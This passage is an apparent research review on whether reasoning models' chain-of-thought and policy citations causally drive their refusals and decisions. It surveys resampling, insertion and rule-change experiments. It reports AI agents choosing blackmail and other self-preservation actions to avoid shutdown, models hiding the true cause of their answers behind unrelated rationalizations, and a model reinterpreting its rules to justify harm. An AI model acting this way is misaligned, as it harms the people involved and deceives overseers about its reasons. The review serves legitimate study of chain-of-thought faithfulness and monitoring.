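Averaged over all layers, the score was 0.0014 for Qwen3-8B and 0.0000 for Qwen3-4B. Training seemed to affect the score more than model size did. Phi-4-mini-reasoning scored 0.082, while phi-4, which is nearly four times as large but had no special training for reasoning, scored 0.0065. On math word problems, scores tended to be higher when the answer took several steps of arithmetic.

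Yet the text in Qwen3-8B's reasoning can greatly change its answers. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked the model for lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the twentieth century, and inserted a sentence into its reasoning telling it to leave out an obvious choice, such as Einstein. The share of lists that included the obvious choice fell from 99.6% to 13.9% when the sentence gave a plausible reason, and to 7.8% when the reason was hatred of humans. Two much larger models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B, also usually followed the inserted sentence.

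Four of these studies tested Qwen3-8B, which makes the differences between their methods easier to see:

| Study | Task | What changed | Result for Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* | Harmful and borderline requests | Which of its own chains the model answered from | Standard deviation fell from 0.105 to 0.065 |
| Ri and colleagues | Harmful and harmless requests | How much of the chain the model had before answering | Answers mostly agreed from the first 20% onward |
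| Hao and colleagues | Ranked lists | An inserted instruction to omit an item | Inclusion fell by 86 to 92 percentage points |
| Sathyanarayanan and colleagues | Yes-or-no factual questions | Activations at the reasoning tokens, one layer at a time | Average score of 0.0014 out of 1 |

The last two results can both be right, because the studies tested different things. Hao and colleagues tested whether text in the reasoning can override what the model would otherwise do, while Sathyanarayanan and colleagues tested whether the model needed its reasoning to reach an answer. Cox and colleagues found both patterns in the models they tested. Hao and colleagues also inserted a direct instruction that the model was very unlikely to write itself, so an ordinary rule citation probably has a much smaller effect than the one they measured.

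The near-zero scores may also understate how much the model uses its reasoning. A model's early layers can transfer information from the reasoning tokens to later tokens. Replacing the activations at the reasoning tokens in a higher layer then has no effect, because the later tokens already hold that information. Sathyanarayanan and colleagues acknowledge that a low score may therefore not mean that the model bypasses its reasoning completely. Averaging across layers lowers the score further. If Qwen3-8B depended completely on its reasoning tokens at one of its 36 layers and not at all at the others, it would score only 0.028.

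The bypass scores are weaker evidence about refusals than the experiments that compared refusal rates directly, because Sathyanarayanan and colleagues measured the probability of factual answers, many of which a model may remember, and didn't test gpt-oss-20b. When Hao and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B why it had left out the obvious item, it acknowledged the inserted reason in only 14% of cases when the reason was plausible and 1% when it was hateful. Otherwise it rationalized its answer with unrelated explanations, such as wanting a more diverse list, even though the text in its reasoning had determined the answer.

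## What happens when the sentence citing the rule is removed or replaced?

Comparing whole chains of thought can show that the reasoning affects refusals, but it can't show that the sentence citing the policy does. To test that sentence, researchers have to change it and keep the rest of the reasoning the same.

### Early edits to the reasoning

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) edited the reasoning of a 175-billion-parameter assistant on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. In one test, they cut the reasoning short and made the assistant answer from what was left. In another, a second model rewrote one sentence to contain a mistake, and the assistant continued from there. In other tests, they reworded the reasoning or replaced it with dots.

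The scores below for cuts and mistakes measure how often the answer changed, averaged over the intervention points. They range from 0 (never) to 1 (always).

| Task | Accuracy gain from reasoning | Score for cuts | Score for mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra problems (AQuA) | 15.3 points | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| Logic questions (LogiQA) | 1.0 point | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 3.8 points | 0.12 | 0.21 |
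| Easy school science (ARC) | 0.8 points | 0.02 | 0.07 |

Reasoning hardly raised accuracy on the logic questions, but it influenced the answers there more than on any other task except algebra. A rule citation could work the same way, changing borderline decisions without improving them. Replacing the reasoning with dots gave no gain in accuracy, and rewording it made little difference, so the benefit of reasoning seems to come from its content. On most tasks, reasoning influenced larger models' answers less.

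These chains of thought averaged four sentences. Today's reasoning models write far more and often correct themselves, which makes edits to their reasoning harder to interpret. If a model gives its original answer despite an inserted mistake, it may have ignored the reasoning, or it may have noticed the mistake and corrected it. Cutting the reasoning short also removes everything after the cut, so it can't isolate the effect of one sentence.

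### Resampling from one sentence

Later studies let the model write the replacement text itself. *Thought Anchors* (2025) scored sentences this way, and Macar and colleagues extended the method in *Thought Branches*. It works as follows:

1. Take a finished chain of thought and choose a sentence, S.
2. Keep everything up to and including S, let the model write the rest many times, and record the outcomes.
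3. Go back to just before S and let the model continue from there many times. Each time, it writes some new sentence in place of S.
4. Discard the rollouts in which the new sentence means much the same as S. Macar and colleagues judge this with an embedding, a vector that represents a sentence's meaning, and count a sentence as different if its similarity to S is below the median.
5. Compare the two sets of outcomes.

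Step 4 matters most for sentences that a model nearly always writes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model cites its policy in 95% of rollouts, and refuses 90% of the time with the citation and 20% of the time without it. If we resample from just before the citation and keep every rollout, the model refuses 86.5% of the time, because it usually writes the citation again. Comparing that with 90% makes the citation seem to add 3.5 points, when its real effect is 70 points. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* keeps every rollout in its sentence-by-sentence curves, so they could miss a citation like this.

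The comparison in step 5 produces a score called counterfactual importance, which is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. If p(a) is the share of rollouts with outcome a when S is present and p′(a) is the share when it is replaced, the score is

D = Σ p′(a) ln(p′(a) / p(a)).

In the privacy example, refusals fell from 90% to 85% without the citation, which gives

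0.85 ln(0.85/0.90) + 0.15 ln(0.15/0.10) ≈ 0.012 nats,

where a nat is the unit that goes with natural logarithms. If refusals had fallen to 20%, the score would be

0.20 ln(0.20/0.90) + 0.80 ln(0.80/0.10) ≈ 1.36 nats.

The second drop is 14 times as large as the first, but its score is more than 100 times as large, so this scale makes small effects look even smaller.

A model may also drop an idea and return to it three sentences later. To measure this, Macar and colleagues resample from the target sentence and search the new text for the closest match to that sentence. If the match is close enough, they resample again from there and repeat this until the idea no longer returns. An idea's resilience is the number of rounds it lasts.

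They then calculate a stricter score, counterfactual++ importance, which uses the same formula but counts only rollouts in which the idea never reappears.

This stricter score can exaggerate a sentence's effect, because the model partly determines which rollouts count. Suppose that citing a policy has no effect and the model refuses in 90% of rollouts. If it cites the policy in 95% of its refusals and in 20% of the rollouts where it complies, only 36% of the rollouts without a citation are refusals. The citation seems to have a large effect, but only because a model that is going to comply has less reason to mention a policy against complying.

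### Stated self-preservation and blackmail

Macar and colleagues applied these measures to a scenario in which Alex, an AI assistant reading a company's email, learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to wipe Alex at 5pm. For each of four open reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1, they took 20 chains of thought that ended in blackmail and sampled 100 rollouts per sentence. A judge model sorted the outcomes into six categories, from accepting the shutdown to explicit blackmail.

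Sentences that stated a wish to survive, such as "My primary goal is survival," were the easiest to remove, disappearing after about one to four rounds of resampling. They scored only 0.001 to 0.003 on the stricter measure of importance. If there were two outcomes and a starting rate of 90%, that score would correspond to a change of roughly 1 to 2.5 percentage points. Inserting them also had almost no effect on the blackmail rate. Sentences that formed a plan, such as threatening the executive with exposure, had higher importance scores.

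The result for self-preservation is fairly convincing, since the stricter score tends to exaggerate effects and still showed almost none. The labelling also made an effect easier to find, because any plan that emphasised survival counted as self-preservation. The result for plans is weaker evidence. A rollout in which the model never plans blackmail will rarely end in blackmail, so a high score may reflect which rollouts remained. A plan to send the threat is also almost the decision itself.

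With the original, less strict score, all types of sentence looked about equally important, so the contrast depends on the stricter measure. Macar and colleagues describe the self-preservation result as a null finding and don't claim that it settles whether the models were trying to preserve themselves. The threat of deletion stayed in the prompt and could have influenced the models even without any sentence about survival in their reasoning.

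Another sentence from these runs, "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", resembles a rule citation because it states a principle as grounds for an action. Since such a sentence can have so little effect, rule citations might too. However, deliberative alignment trains models to cite policies and refuse requests on that basis, while nothing suggests that these models were similarly trained to cite survival.

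### When reasoning predicts behaviour without causing it

In a larger study, reasoning about survival predicted behaviour well. *SURVIVAL* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models in 142 scenarios where a simulated person leaves the AI agent to decide something about itself, such as whether to shut down. The reasoning was also available for three of the models. One model judged that reasoning and another judged the agent's behaviour, and neither saw the other's verdict.

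When the reasoning mentioned the agent's survival and didn't dismiss it, the agent acted to preserve itself in 59% to 73% of episodes, depending on the model. When the reasoning dismissed survival as a reason, the agent did so in 14% to 20% of episodes.

Both studies can be right, because the same cause can produce both the reasoning and the behaviour. Here that cause is most likely the threat to the agent. When Zhang and colleagues replaced permanent deletion with a restricted mode, only 4% of gpt-oss-120b's episodes included a mention of its survival, compared with 45% to 67% in the other conditions. Across all 15 models, the share of episodes in which agents blocked the intended outcome to preserve themselves fell from 24% to 12%. Deleting the sentences about survival while leaving the threat in place might have changed the agents' behaviour very little.

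The two studies also make different comparisons. A model that dismisses survival in its reasoning has often nearly decided to comply, so such reasoning naturally predicts compliance. Macar and colleagues started only from reasoning chains that ended in blackmail, and removing a remark about survival from these chains doesn't show how the model would act if it argued against survival.

The reasons agents gave in *SURVAIVAL* did carry information about what caused their behavior. When the threat was lower, the share of all episodes in which agents preserved themselves and cited their own fate fell from 10% to 3%, while the share in which they preserved themselves and cited their task stayed at 12%. A policy citation might similarly help a monitor predict a refusal and identify its cause, although the sentence itself doesn't affect the decision. But a prediction that relies on a common cause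 of the citation and the refusal can fail when that cause changes, for instance if a developer rewrites the policy.

### Edits the model could have written

Researchers who replace a sentence must also decide who writes the new one. The edit is on-policy if the model could plausibly have written the new sentence at that point, and off-policy if it would not have, such as when the researchers write the sentence themselves or copy it from another context.

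Macar and colleagues compared off-policy and on-policy sentences in the blackmail scenario and a similar one about whistleblowing. The sentences they inserted expressed doubt, ethical concern or another reason to reconsider. They wrote the off-policy sentences by hand or took them from other models or from other runs of the same model. For the on-policy sentences, they sampled many continuations at the chosen point and kept those with the intended meaning.

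The off-policy sentences mostly had effects near zero. The on-policy ones had much larger effects, in some cases eliminating blackmail or whistleblowing entirely.

A language model has no record of who wrote a token, so the difference must come from the text itself and how well it fits what came before. Content may explain some of it. In one published example, the on-policy sentence dismissed a specific idea as speculative, while a handwritten sentence in another example said only that the model wasn't sure. The specific objection gives the model more to respond to.

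Handwritten and on-policy sentences differed less in the immediate reactions they produced than in the final outcomes. In the blackmail scenario, the model changed its plan right after 64.7% of handwritten sentences and 67.4% of on-policy ones. It ignored 24.5% of the handwritten sentences and 11.4% of the on-policy ones. On mathematics problems, it instead ignored more of the on-policy sentences (32.3%) than the handwritten ones (9.2%). Macar and colleagues suggest that corrections in mathematics depend less on context.

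Forceful off-policy text can also strongly affect a model's output. Hao and colleagues inserted an instruction to leave out an obvious answer, and it changed most of the models' lists. A test that inserts handwritten text can therefore understate how much a model uses its own reasoning if the text is mild, or overstate it if the text is a blunt order.

### Influence spread over many sentences

Even a well-fitted edit to one sentence can miss an influence that builds up over the whole chain of thought. Macar and colleagues found this when they gave a distilled 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model exam questions with a note that a professor favoured a particular wrong answer. They kept 40 questions on which the hint raised how often the model gave that answer by at least 10 percentage points. For each question, they chose a chain of thought that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the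 hint.

They then copied the first sentence of that chain under the same question without the hint and let the model finish 100 times. They repeated this with the first two sentences, the first three, and so on. The share of answers matching the hint usually rose gradually, with no single sentence responsible for most of the increase. Deleting any one sentence from such a chain would probably have had little effect on the answer, even though the chain as a whole changed it.

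Their résumé study used a method that takes less compute and can detect small effects. For each combination of résumé and candidate name, they generated 500 chains of thought and resampled only once from each sentence. They then grouped similar sentences and, for each group, averaged how much the chance of an interview changed when the model wrote a sentence from that group.

Some of these sentences restate the standard for the decision, so they are the study's closest equivalent to rule citations. A reminder that the question was only whether to interview the candidate raised the chance of a yes for all eight résumés, by 1.2 to 7.5 percentage points. Remarks that the job was mid-level usually lowered it, mostly by one or two points. These figures compare the chance of a yes just before and just after the sentence, so they may understate the effect of sentences that the model was likely to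 write anyway.

So stating a standard can change a decision, at least in Qwen3-8B and when the decision is close. Macar and colleagues chose these résumés because the model's answers to them varied. On average, it recommended an interview 46% of the time.

### How models respond to inserted text

Reasoning models are good at recovering from bad text in their reasoning. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) made seven kinds of change to the reasoning of nine open models. These included wrong steps, false facts, random characters and passages from Wikipedia. In most cases, the models still reached the right answer in a majority of eight attempts.

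Expressions of doubt such as "Wait" seem to help. They usually appeared in about 15% of sentences, became much more common after most of the changes, and returned to their usual rate within about five sentences. When the researchers added "Wait" after an unrelated passage near the start, the share of problems that models solved in most attempts rose by 20.5 percentage points on a set of logic tasks.

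Rewording the reasoning without changing its meaning caused the most consistent loss of accuracy. It removed many expressions of doubt, and several models then wrote about 60% less. Lanham and colleagues had found that rewording made little difference, but their assistant's four-sentence chains of reasoning probably contained less self-correction for rewording to remove.

von Recum and colleagues tested only problems that every model had already solved, and a model can repair a wrong sum by calculating it again. It can't check a false rule citation in the same way. If the rule is in the prompt, the model can reread it, but if the model learned the rule in training, it has only its memory of the rule to check against.

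*RFEval* (Han, Lee and Do, 2026) inserts a whole argument for a wrong answer, written by OpenAI's o3, at the start of the model's reasoning. The benchmark has 7,186 such items across seven tasks. A model counts as faithful on an item if the argument changes its answer or the position it takes in its reasoning, and if its output is internally consistent both with and without the argument. The model may reject the argument, but it has to identify the flaw.

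Twelve open models failed this test on 49.7% of items. Most failures were inconsistencies, such as abandoning the inserted argument without comment, and in fewer cases the argument had no effect. The models passed on 70% of items about legal decisions, which are the closest to applying a policy, but on only 28% in mathematics and 24% in programming.

The two gpt-oss models were among the weakest, scoring 32% (20 billion parameters) and 27.5% (120 billion) overall. They often departed from the inserted argument as soon as they began writing. Their low scores may reflect how they treat unfamiliar text more than how much they rely on their own reasoning, because a model that silently discards an argument it would never have made fails the test even if it depends on the arguments it does make.

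In *Schrödinger's CoT*, Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026) asked gpt-oss-20b to add three-digit numbers and changed a digit in one step of its working. On average, the next number followed the altered digit only 39.3% of the time. Even when the model only had to copy the total from its working, it gave the original total rather than the altered one about half the time.

When the model could continue freely, it openly corrected the error in 73.3% of the 60 cases that the researchers labelled by hand. In another 23.3%, it reached the right answer through a contrived extra step or by ignoring its own working. In the remaining 3.3%, it carried the error through to a wrong answer.

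Kang and colleagues argue that the edit itself changes how the model calculates. They left the text as it was and changed the activations for a step, one layer at a time. Changes in the middle layers usually carried through to the next number, but changes in the earliest layers, which have much the same effect as editing the text, usually didn't. They suggest that the early layers detect an inconsistency and the model then relies on other information. If so, editing a step may seem to have no effect even when the model normally uses that step.

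### What a null result from a handwritten edit is worth

Suppose researchers replace "The policy forbids this" with "The policy allows this" in a model's reasoning, and the model still refuses the request. The original citation may have had no effect on the decision, but the model may also have recognised the new sentence as false, restated the rule two lines later, or had other sufficient reasons to refuse.

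A null result is weaker evidence against the citation mattering when the edit would often fail even if the citation did matter. Suppose the odds are even that the citation matters, and the edit would change the refusal rate 40% of the time if it does and 5% of the time, by chance, if it doesn't. These numbers are invented, but the experiments above make a low success rate plausible. A null result would then lower the probability that the citation matters only from 50% to 39%. With a method that would detect a real effect 90% of the time, it would lower the probability to about 10%.

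Editing the sentence by hand is more informative when it changes the decision, because that shows the model uses text at that point. It still doesn't show that the model's own citation had the same influence.

A null result is most convincing when the model itself replaced the sentence, the sentence never reappeared, and its absence made no difference to the decision. The self-preservation sentences come close to meeting these conditions. Even there, another sentence may have had the same effect, so researchers also need to insert the sentence into reasoning that lacked it.

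### An experiment on rule citations

No study seems to have resampled the sentences in which a model cites its policy. The closest study is *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, which resampled refusals by gpt-oss-20b one sentence at a time. But it tracked the outcome by each sentence's position in the reasoning, not by whether the sentence cited a policy. The same methods could directly test whether citing a policy affects the decision.

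gpt-oss-20b is a good first choice because it learned to reason about policies and its weights are public. Researchers would need requests that it sometimes refuses and sometimes answers. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* selected prompts whose answers had a standard deviation of at least 0.43 overall and at most 0.03 among answers that followed the same chain of thought. If every answer is a clear refusal or clear compliance, the first threshold means a refusal rate between about 25% and 75%.

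Requests with competing considerations would be especially useful. Basu and Chakraborty gave four models film reviews to assess and deleted one step of their reasoning. In three of the models, this changed the answer 28% to 35% of the time when the review had conflicting signals, compared with 3% to 18% when it had a single clear signal. The fourth, MiniMax-M2.5, changed its answer at least 99% of the time with both kinds of review. The sample should also include chains in which the model cites a policy and complies, since the blackmail study started only from runs with the same outcome.

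To remove the rule from the reasoning, the researchers would regenerate each sentence in which the model begins to cite or paraphrase it, then let the model continue. A judge model should identify the citations, because an embedding may treat "the policy forbids this" and "the policy allows this" as similar. Regenerating single sentences should introduce less bias than discarding whole rollouts, but some bias would remain. The model might replace a citation that forbids the request with one that permits it, so the researchers should also separately analyse the rollouts in which the replacement neither forbids nor permits the request.

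One control should apply the same procedure to another kind of sentence that often accompanies refusals, such as a remark that the topic is sensitive. If refusals fell just as much, the cause could be the disruption or the selection of rollouts rather than anything specific to the rule. A second control would resample from the same point without removing anything.

When a reasoning chain cites no rule, the researchers would sample continuations until the model wrote a sentence citing one, insert that sentence into the chain, and let the model finish. They could repeat this after removing the model's other arguments for refusing, to see whether the citation alone is enough to make it refuse.

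With refusal rates near 50%, 100 rollouts per condition would usually detect a 20-point change on a single prompt, while detecting a 10-point change would take nearly 400. Running 100 rollouts per condition on each of 50 prompts could detect an average change of about 3 points, and four conditions would require 20,000 rollouts. The researchers should report the change in the refusal rate instead of the KL divergence, because KL divergence doesn't show the direction of a change and sampling noise always pushes it above zero.

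If removing the citation reduced refusals much more than removing the control sentence did, the citation would be helping to cause them. If only inserting the citation had an effect, it would be one of several sufficient reasons for refusing. If neither removing nor inserting it had an effect, the sentence would play no causal role in these cases, though the rule itself still might.

The citation might also keep returning even if the researchers repeatedly removed it. That would show that the request or the model's training strongly prompts the citation, but not whether the citation affects the refusal. In the blackmail study, plans were harder to remove than statements about survival and seemed to affect the decision more. But a model with deliberative alignment might restate its policy just as persistently out of habit, without the restatement affecting its decision.

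Only the developers of the strongest models can easily test whether removing or replacing the citation changes those models' decisions. Han and colleagues found that closed models often have integrity checks that make it difficult to edit their reasoning. When they supplied the altered reasoning through the conversation instead, the models often treated it as something the user had written.

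## Does the decision change when the rule changes?

The rule-change test keeps the case fixed, changes the rule, and checks whether the decision changes. It is the most direct way to find out whether the rule governs the decision, because a rule governs a decision if changing the rule would change the decision. When the reasoning is edited instead, the model may treat the edits as mistakes and correct them. Rewriting the rule in the prompt avoids this problem, because a model's instructions normally come from someone else and the new rule looks no stranger than the original.

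Moderation models, often called guards, make the test easy to run. A guard reads a conversation or looks at an image and decides whether it violates a policy. Early guards learned a fixed list of harms, such as violence and self-harm. That list wouldn't have helped Air Canada, which was legally responsible for refunds its chatbot had offered by mistake. In *DynaGuard*, Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues (2025) use this case to argue for guards that can check a chatbot against any policy the operator writes in the prompt.

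Researchers can therefore replace a rule without retraining the model. But a guard judges someone else's behaviour, so it may follow its rules more or less closely than a model deciding whether to refuse.

### Deleting the violated rule

In *LPG*, Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026) took conversations that violated a policy and deleted from the policy only the rules that each conversation broke. The edited policy allows the conversation, so a guard model that follows it should change its verdict from unsafe to safe. Qwen3-4B, a small general-purpose model, did so in 64% of cases, or 82% with its reasoning turned on. DynaGuard-8B, which Hoover and colleagues trained to apply custom policies, did so in only 36%.

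These figures are confounded because models tend to answer "safe" when rules are missing. When Li, Zhao and Xiao deleted the whole policy, F1 scores fell to below 6 for Qwen3-4B (from 26.9), Qwen3-4B with reasoning (from 55.1) and DynaGuard-8B (from 56.6). A change to "safe" after one rule is deleted may therefore mean that the model responded to the loss of that particular rule, or only that a shorter policy made it more likely to answer "safe". Li, Zhao and Xiao also don't report how they counted violations that a model missed even with the full policy, which could raise or lower the rates.

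The tendency to answer "safe" can only raise the rate, so it can't explain DynaGuard's low score. With no policy, DynaGuard flagged almost nothing correctly, but it often seems to have kept flagging conversations when the policy lacked the relevant rule. Perhaps having any policy, relevant or not, is enough to make it flag a suspicious conversation. It could have learned this from its training data, because Hoover and colleagues generated each conversation to fit a particular policy. A conversation in which the chatbot broke a rule therefore normally came with that rule attached.

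*LPG* also tested guards by reordering the rules, which doesn't change their meaning. DynaGuard-8B's accuracy fell from 81.7% to 74.2%. Qwen3-4B's verdicts were consistent across orderings 79.6% of the time, or 89.1% with reasoning. Some of the changes after a deletion probably came from the same kind of instability.

The missing control is to delete a rule that the conversation doesn't violate. The correct verdict is still "unsafe", so the share of verdicts that change to "safe" measures the effect of deletion itself, regardless of the rule's content. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 82% of unsafe verdicts change when researchers delete the violated rule and 10% change when they delete an unrelated rule of similar length. The violated rule's content then accounts for 72 percentage points. If 60% change after the unrelated deletion, the content accounts for only 22 points.

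Researchers could also run the test in the other direction, starting with a conversation that the policy allows and adding a rule against it. A model that defaults to "safe" should change its verdict to "unsafe" only if the new rule has some effect. Adding an unrelated rule would again serve as the control.

In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) compared policy changes that should matter with changes that shouldn't. They tested models that judge whether an AI agent's recorded actions were safe under a written policy. In one condition, they replaced a strict policy with a lenient one, for example by changing "any violation" to "clear and significant violations". In the other, they reworded the policy or moved its exceptions, and three annotators certified that the meaning was the same. They also reran identical prompts to measure how often verdicts changed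 by chance.

The lenient policy changed 32% to 71% of verdicts in four small commercial models, almost always from unsafe to safe. Rewrites with the same meaning changed at most 9.1% beyond the chance rate, and a larger model, GPT-5.6-sol, showed no excess changes. Weng and colleagues conclude that judges react about as strongly to rewording as to a change in meaning, but their own figures suggest a clear difference. The direction of the changes is weaker evidence, because a generally lenient tone could also have moved verdicts from unsafe to safe without the judge applying any particular rule.

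### One image under two policies

A stricter test gives the model the same case under two policies that require opposite verdicts, and counts a success only if the model gets both right. Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) built this test for images in *PolicyShiftGuard*. For example, a policy for medical education might allow nudity in a medical context, while a policy for a family platform blocks it in every context.

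Three vision models record facts about each image, such as whether it shows a weapon or a medical setting, and a majority vote settles each fact. A fixed program then applies each policy to those facts to produce the correct verdict. The benchmark has 2,000 prompts about 265 images. Every prompt contains seven policies, one for each category of risk, and the image is unsafe if any of them blocks it. Because a prompt can mix strict and permissive policies, its overall tone should be a poor guide to the answer.

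For each image and category, Song and colleagues pair every policy that blocks the image with every policy that allows it. A model's score is the percentage of pairs in which it gets both verdicts right, averaged over all images and categories. A model that ignores the policy gives the same answer both times and scores 0, while one that flips a coin each time scores 25 on average.

| Model | F1 | Both verdicts right |
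|---|---|---|
| GuardReasoner-VL-3B | 59.2 | 3.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 20.6 | 4.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 49.4 | 27.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 39.8 | 18.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 57.8 | 45.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 70.6 | 50.6 |
| PolicyShiftGuard-7B | 76.9 | 72.1 |

GuardReasoner-VL-3B, a specialised guard model, shows why the pairs matter. Its F1 was 59.2, but a model that called every image unsafe would score 67 on a balanced test. GuardReasoner got both verdicts right in only 3.2% of pairs, far below chance, so it must usually have given the same verdict under both policies.

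A model can fail a pair without ignoring the policy, because it may have misread the image or failed to find the one relevant policy among seven. People who judged the images without seeing the labels agreed with them 88% to 90% of the time, so some failures may also come from wrong labels. Success is easier to interpret, because only the policies differ between the two prompts. By this measure, the rule determines the verdict in about half the pairs for the best commercial model Song and colleagues tested, although newer and stronger models are now available. PolicyShiftGuard-7B, which they trained on matched pairs of policies, scored 72.1, up from 4.8 for the Qwen model they started with.

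### Changing the facts instead of the rule

A model can also get both halves of a pair right without reading the rule, if the facts change and the rule stays the same. Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) faced this problem in *Can a Cacheable Decision Model Follow Rules?*. Their model, Certo, is based on Qwen3-4B and scores a list of possible actions instead of writing text. To save time, one version encodes the actions separately from the situation and its rules, then reuses the encodings. That version was much worse at choosing the action a rule required.

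Rajput and colleagues trained the model further on pairs of situations that differed in one condition. In their example, the policy says to release a payment unless the request is past the deadline, in which case the correct action is "deny_out_of_window". The request meets the deadline in one situation and misses it in the other. On 150 new pairs, the share in which the model chose correctly in both situations rose from 30% to 98.7%. A control model given the same amount of training on unrelated data stayed at 29%.

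They still "stop short of calling it rule-following". The pairs show that the model responds to the relevant fact, but it may have learned a general pattern instead of using the rule. In the published example, a model could pick the correct action from its name even with the policy deleted, since "out of window" means much the same as "past the deadline".

Changing only the rule, while keeping the situation and the list of actions fixed, would settle whether the rule causes the decision. If the exception were changed to require sending late requests to a manager, a model that follows the rule would stop denying them. Rajput and colleagues call this the decisive control and propose adding versions with the rule deleted or shuffled, but they haven't run it yet.

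Results on real rules give another reason for caution. On 36 short questions about insurance, policies and contracts, the encoder chose the right answer 50% of the time both before and after the extra training. A slower version that reads the rules and each action together scored 86%. The sample is small, but we would expect at least some improvement if the training had taught the encoder to apply any rule it was given.

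### Rules learned in training

If a model learned the rule in training, the test requires two copies of the model trained on different rules. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) did something close to this in *Model Spec Midtraining*. Their method adds a stage between pretraining on a huge body of text and fine-tuning. In this stage, the model trains on synthetic documents that discuss its specification.

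Researchers wrote two specifications that endorsed the same cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. One explained the preferences by affordability and the other by pro-American values. They trained one copy of Llama 3.1-8B on documents about each specification, then fine-tuned both copies on the same conversations about cheese.

The copies then generalised differently. The first preferred affordable options in art, transport and fashion, and the second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. The cheese conversations were identical, so the difference must come from the documents.

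Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on six models in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* and found a less consistent effect. They separated two ways in which the documents could work. Documents praising affordability might make a model favour cheap things directly, or they might change what it learns from the cheese conversations. To isolate the second effect, they calculated

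T(documents, cheese) − T(no documents, cheese) − T(documents, no cheese) + T(no documents, no cheese),

where T measures how strongly the model expresses the value. Of twelve results, six were clearly positive, one was marginal and five were indistinguishable from zero. For Llama, the effect was 0.16 for pro-American values but −0.04, within the margin of error, for affordability. They had to reconstruct some of the data and trained each version only once.

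This weakens the claim that a specification controls how a model interprets its later training. It matters less to whether the documents influence decisions at all, because a direct effect would also count, and Baines and colleagues found strong evidence of one.

Their own main experiment is a better rule-change test because both versions of the model are scored on the same cases. The model assigns crews to trading voyages in an invented world. The charter version was trained on documents about dispatchers who follow a charter, which ranks qualified crews by criteria such as how few voyages they have had that year. The profit version was trained on documents about dispatchers who choose the cheapest crew. Both were then fine-tuned on 8,192 examples in which the two approaches select the same crew. Baines and colleagues tested GLM-4.5-Air, a 110-billion-parameter model, on cases where the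 approaches select different crews. The charter version followed the charter 90% of the time, and the profit version chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time.

That influence was fragile. When 2% of the fine-tuning examples favoured profit, the charter version followed the charter only 13% of the time. In conversation, however, its knowledge of the charter's clauses and its stated preference for rules over profit were about the same as before. Its answers about its rules would therefore have described a charter that no longer governed most of its decisions.

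A smaller model, Gemma-4-26B-A4B, showed the same split within its reasoning after reinforcement learning on the task. It often used the charter to narrow down the crews, sometimes quoting phrases it had seen only in the documents, and then chose the cheapest crew anyway. Baines and colleagues don't yet know whether it had forgotten some of the rules or was ignoring them. In agent tests by Li, Wichers and colleagues, one model trained on a specification that only listed rules had a 20% rate of policy misuse, meaning it reinterpreted its rules to justify harm.

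These experiments show only that the content of a specification can change a model's decisions, not that the model's stated reasons cause them. In the cheese experiment, Li, Wichers and colleagues scored the models' preferences and opinions but did not score the reasons the models gave. A model trained on the affordability documents might recommend the bus and explain that affordable transport is better. That explanation would name a value that did influence the choice, but the documents could have given the model a preference for cheap options that would influence the choice just as much if the model explained nothing.

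### Following a rule without using the citation

Guard models, which check text against rules, provide good evidence that a model can apply a rule without first writing it down. DynaGuard can reason before its verdict or give the verdict immediately, and its F1 score is only 1.3 points lower without the reasoning. When it gives the verdict first, it can add an explanation afterward. A rule citation in that explanation comes too late to have caused the verdict, though the rule itself may have caused both.

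Li, Zhao and Xiao built a guard model that replaces its written analysis with ten internal vectors that a person can't read, then outputs an answer such as "unsafe, policy 3". On a test that included shuffled policies and deleted rules, its accuracy was less than one percentage point below that of a version that reasoned in words. The model gives its verdict, "unsafe", before it names the rule.

Models sometimes follow rules less well when they reason in writing first. Song and colleagues trained one version of their 7-billion-parameter guard to reason before answering and another to answer at once. After the first stage of training, the version that reasoned got both verdicts right in about 51% of pairs, compared with 70% for the other. But reasoning helped models without this training, raising Qwen3.5-35B-A3B's score from 18.6 to 29.8 and Qwen3-4B's rate in the deletion test from 64% to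 82%. Models that haven't practised applying a policy directly may need to work through it in text, though not necessarily in the sentence that cites it.

In *Cited but Not Consulted*, a study of legal reasoning, Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026) told seven open models with 8 to 70 billion parameters to name the legal authority behind each verdict. They then kept the facts and replaced the authority. In human rights cases, for example, they asked about the article on torture instead of the one on private life. The models named the correct authority in 67% to 100% of outputs, but when the authority changed in the human rights cases, the smaller models changed their verdicts only 31% to 59% of the time.

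An unchanged verdict can be correct, since the same facts may violate both articles or neither. Sadhu and colleagues therefore looked separately at cases where the correct verdicts differ. For confidentiality agreements, where the question was whether the contract contained a particular obligation, there were twelve such cases per model, and 50% to 67% of verdicts changed.

That range is hard to interpret. A model that is right 70% of the time under each obligation, with independent errors, would change its verdict in

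0.7² + 0.3² = 58%

of these cases, and a model that guessed would change it in 50%. The models' accuracy on the contracts was between 58% and 77%, so ordinary mistakes could account for the whole shortfall. Counting only the pairs with two correct verdicts, as Song and colleagues do, would separate careful reading from guessing much better.

Sadhu and colleagues acknowledge that the swap also changes the question the model has to answer. Rewording the question without changing its meaning altered 14% to 23% of verdicts in the human rights cases, well below the effect of the swap for all five models tested. So the authority seems to have some influence. But naming it is poor evidence of that influence, because the prompt required the models to name an authority and they nearly always did, whether or not the verdict changed.

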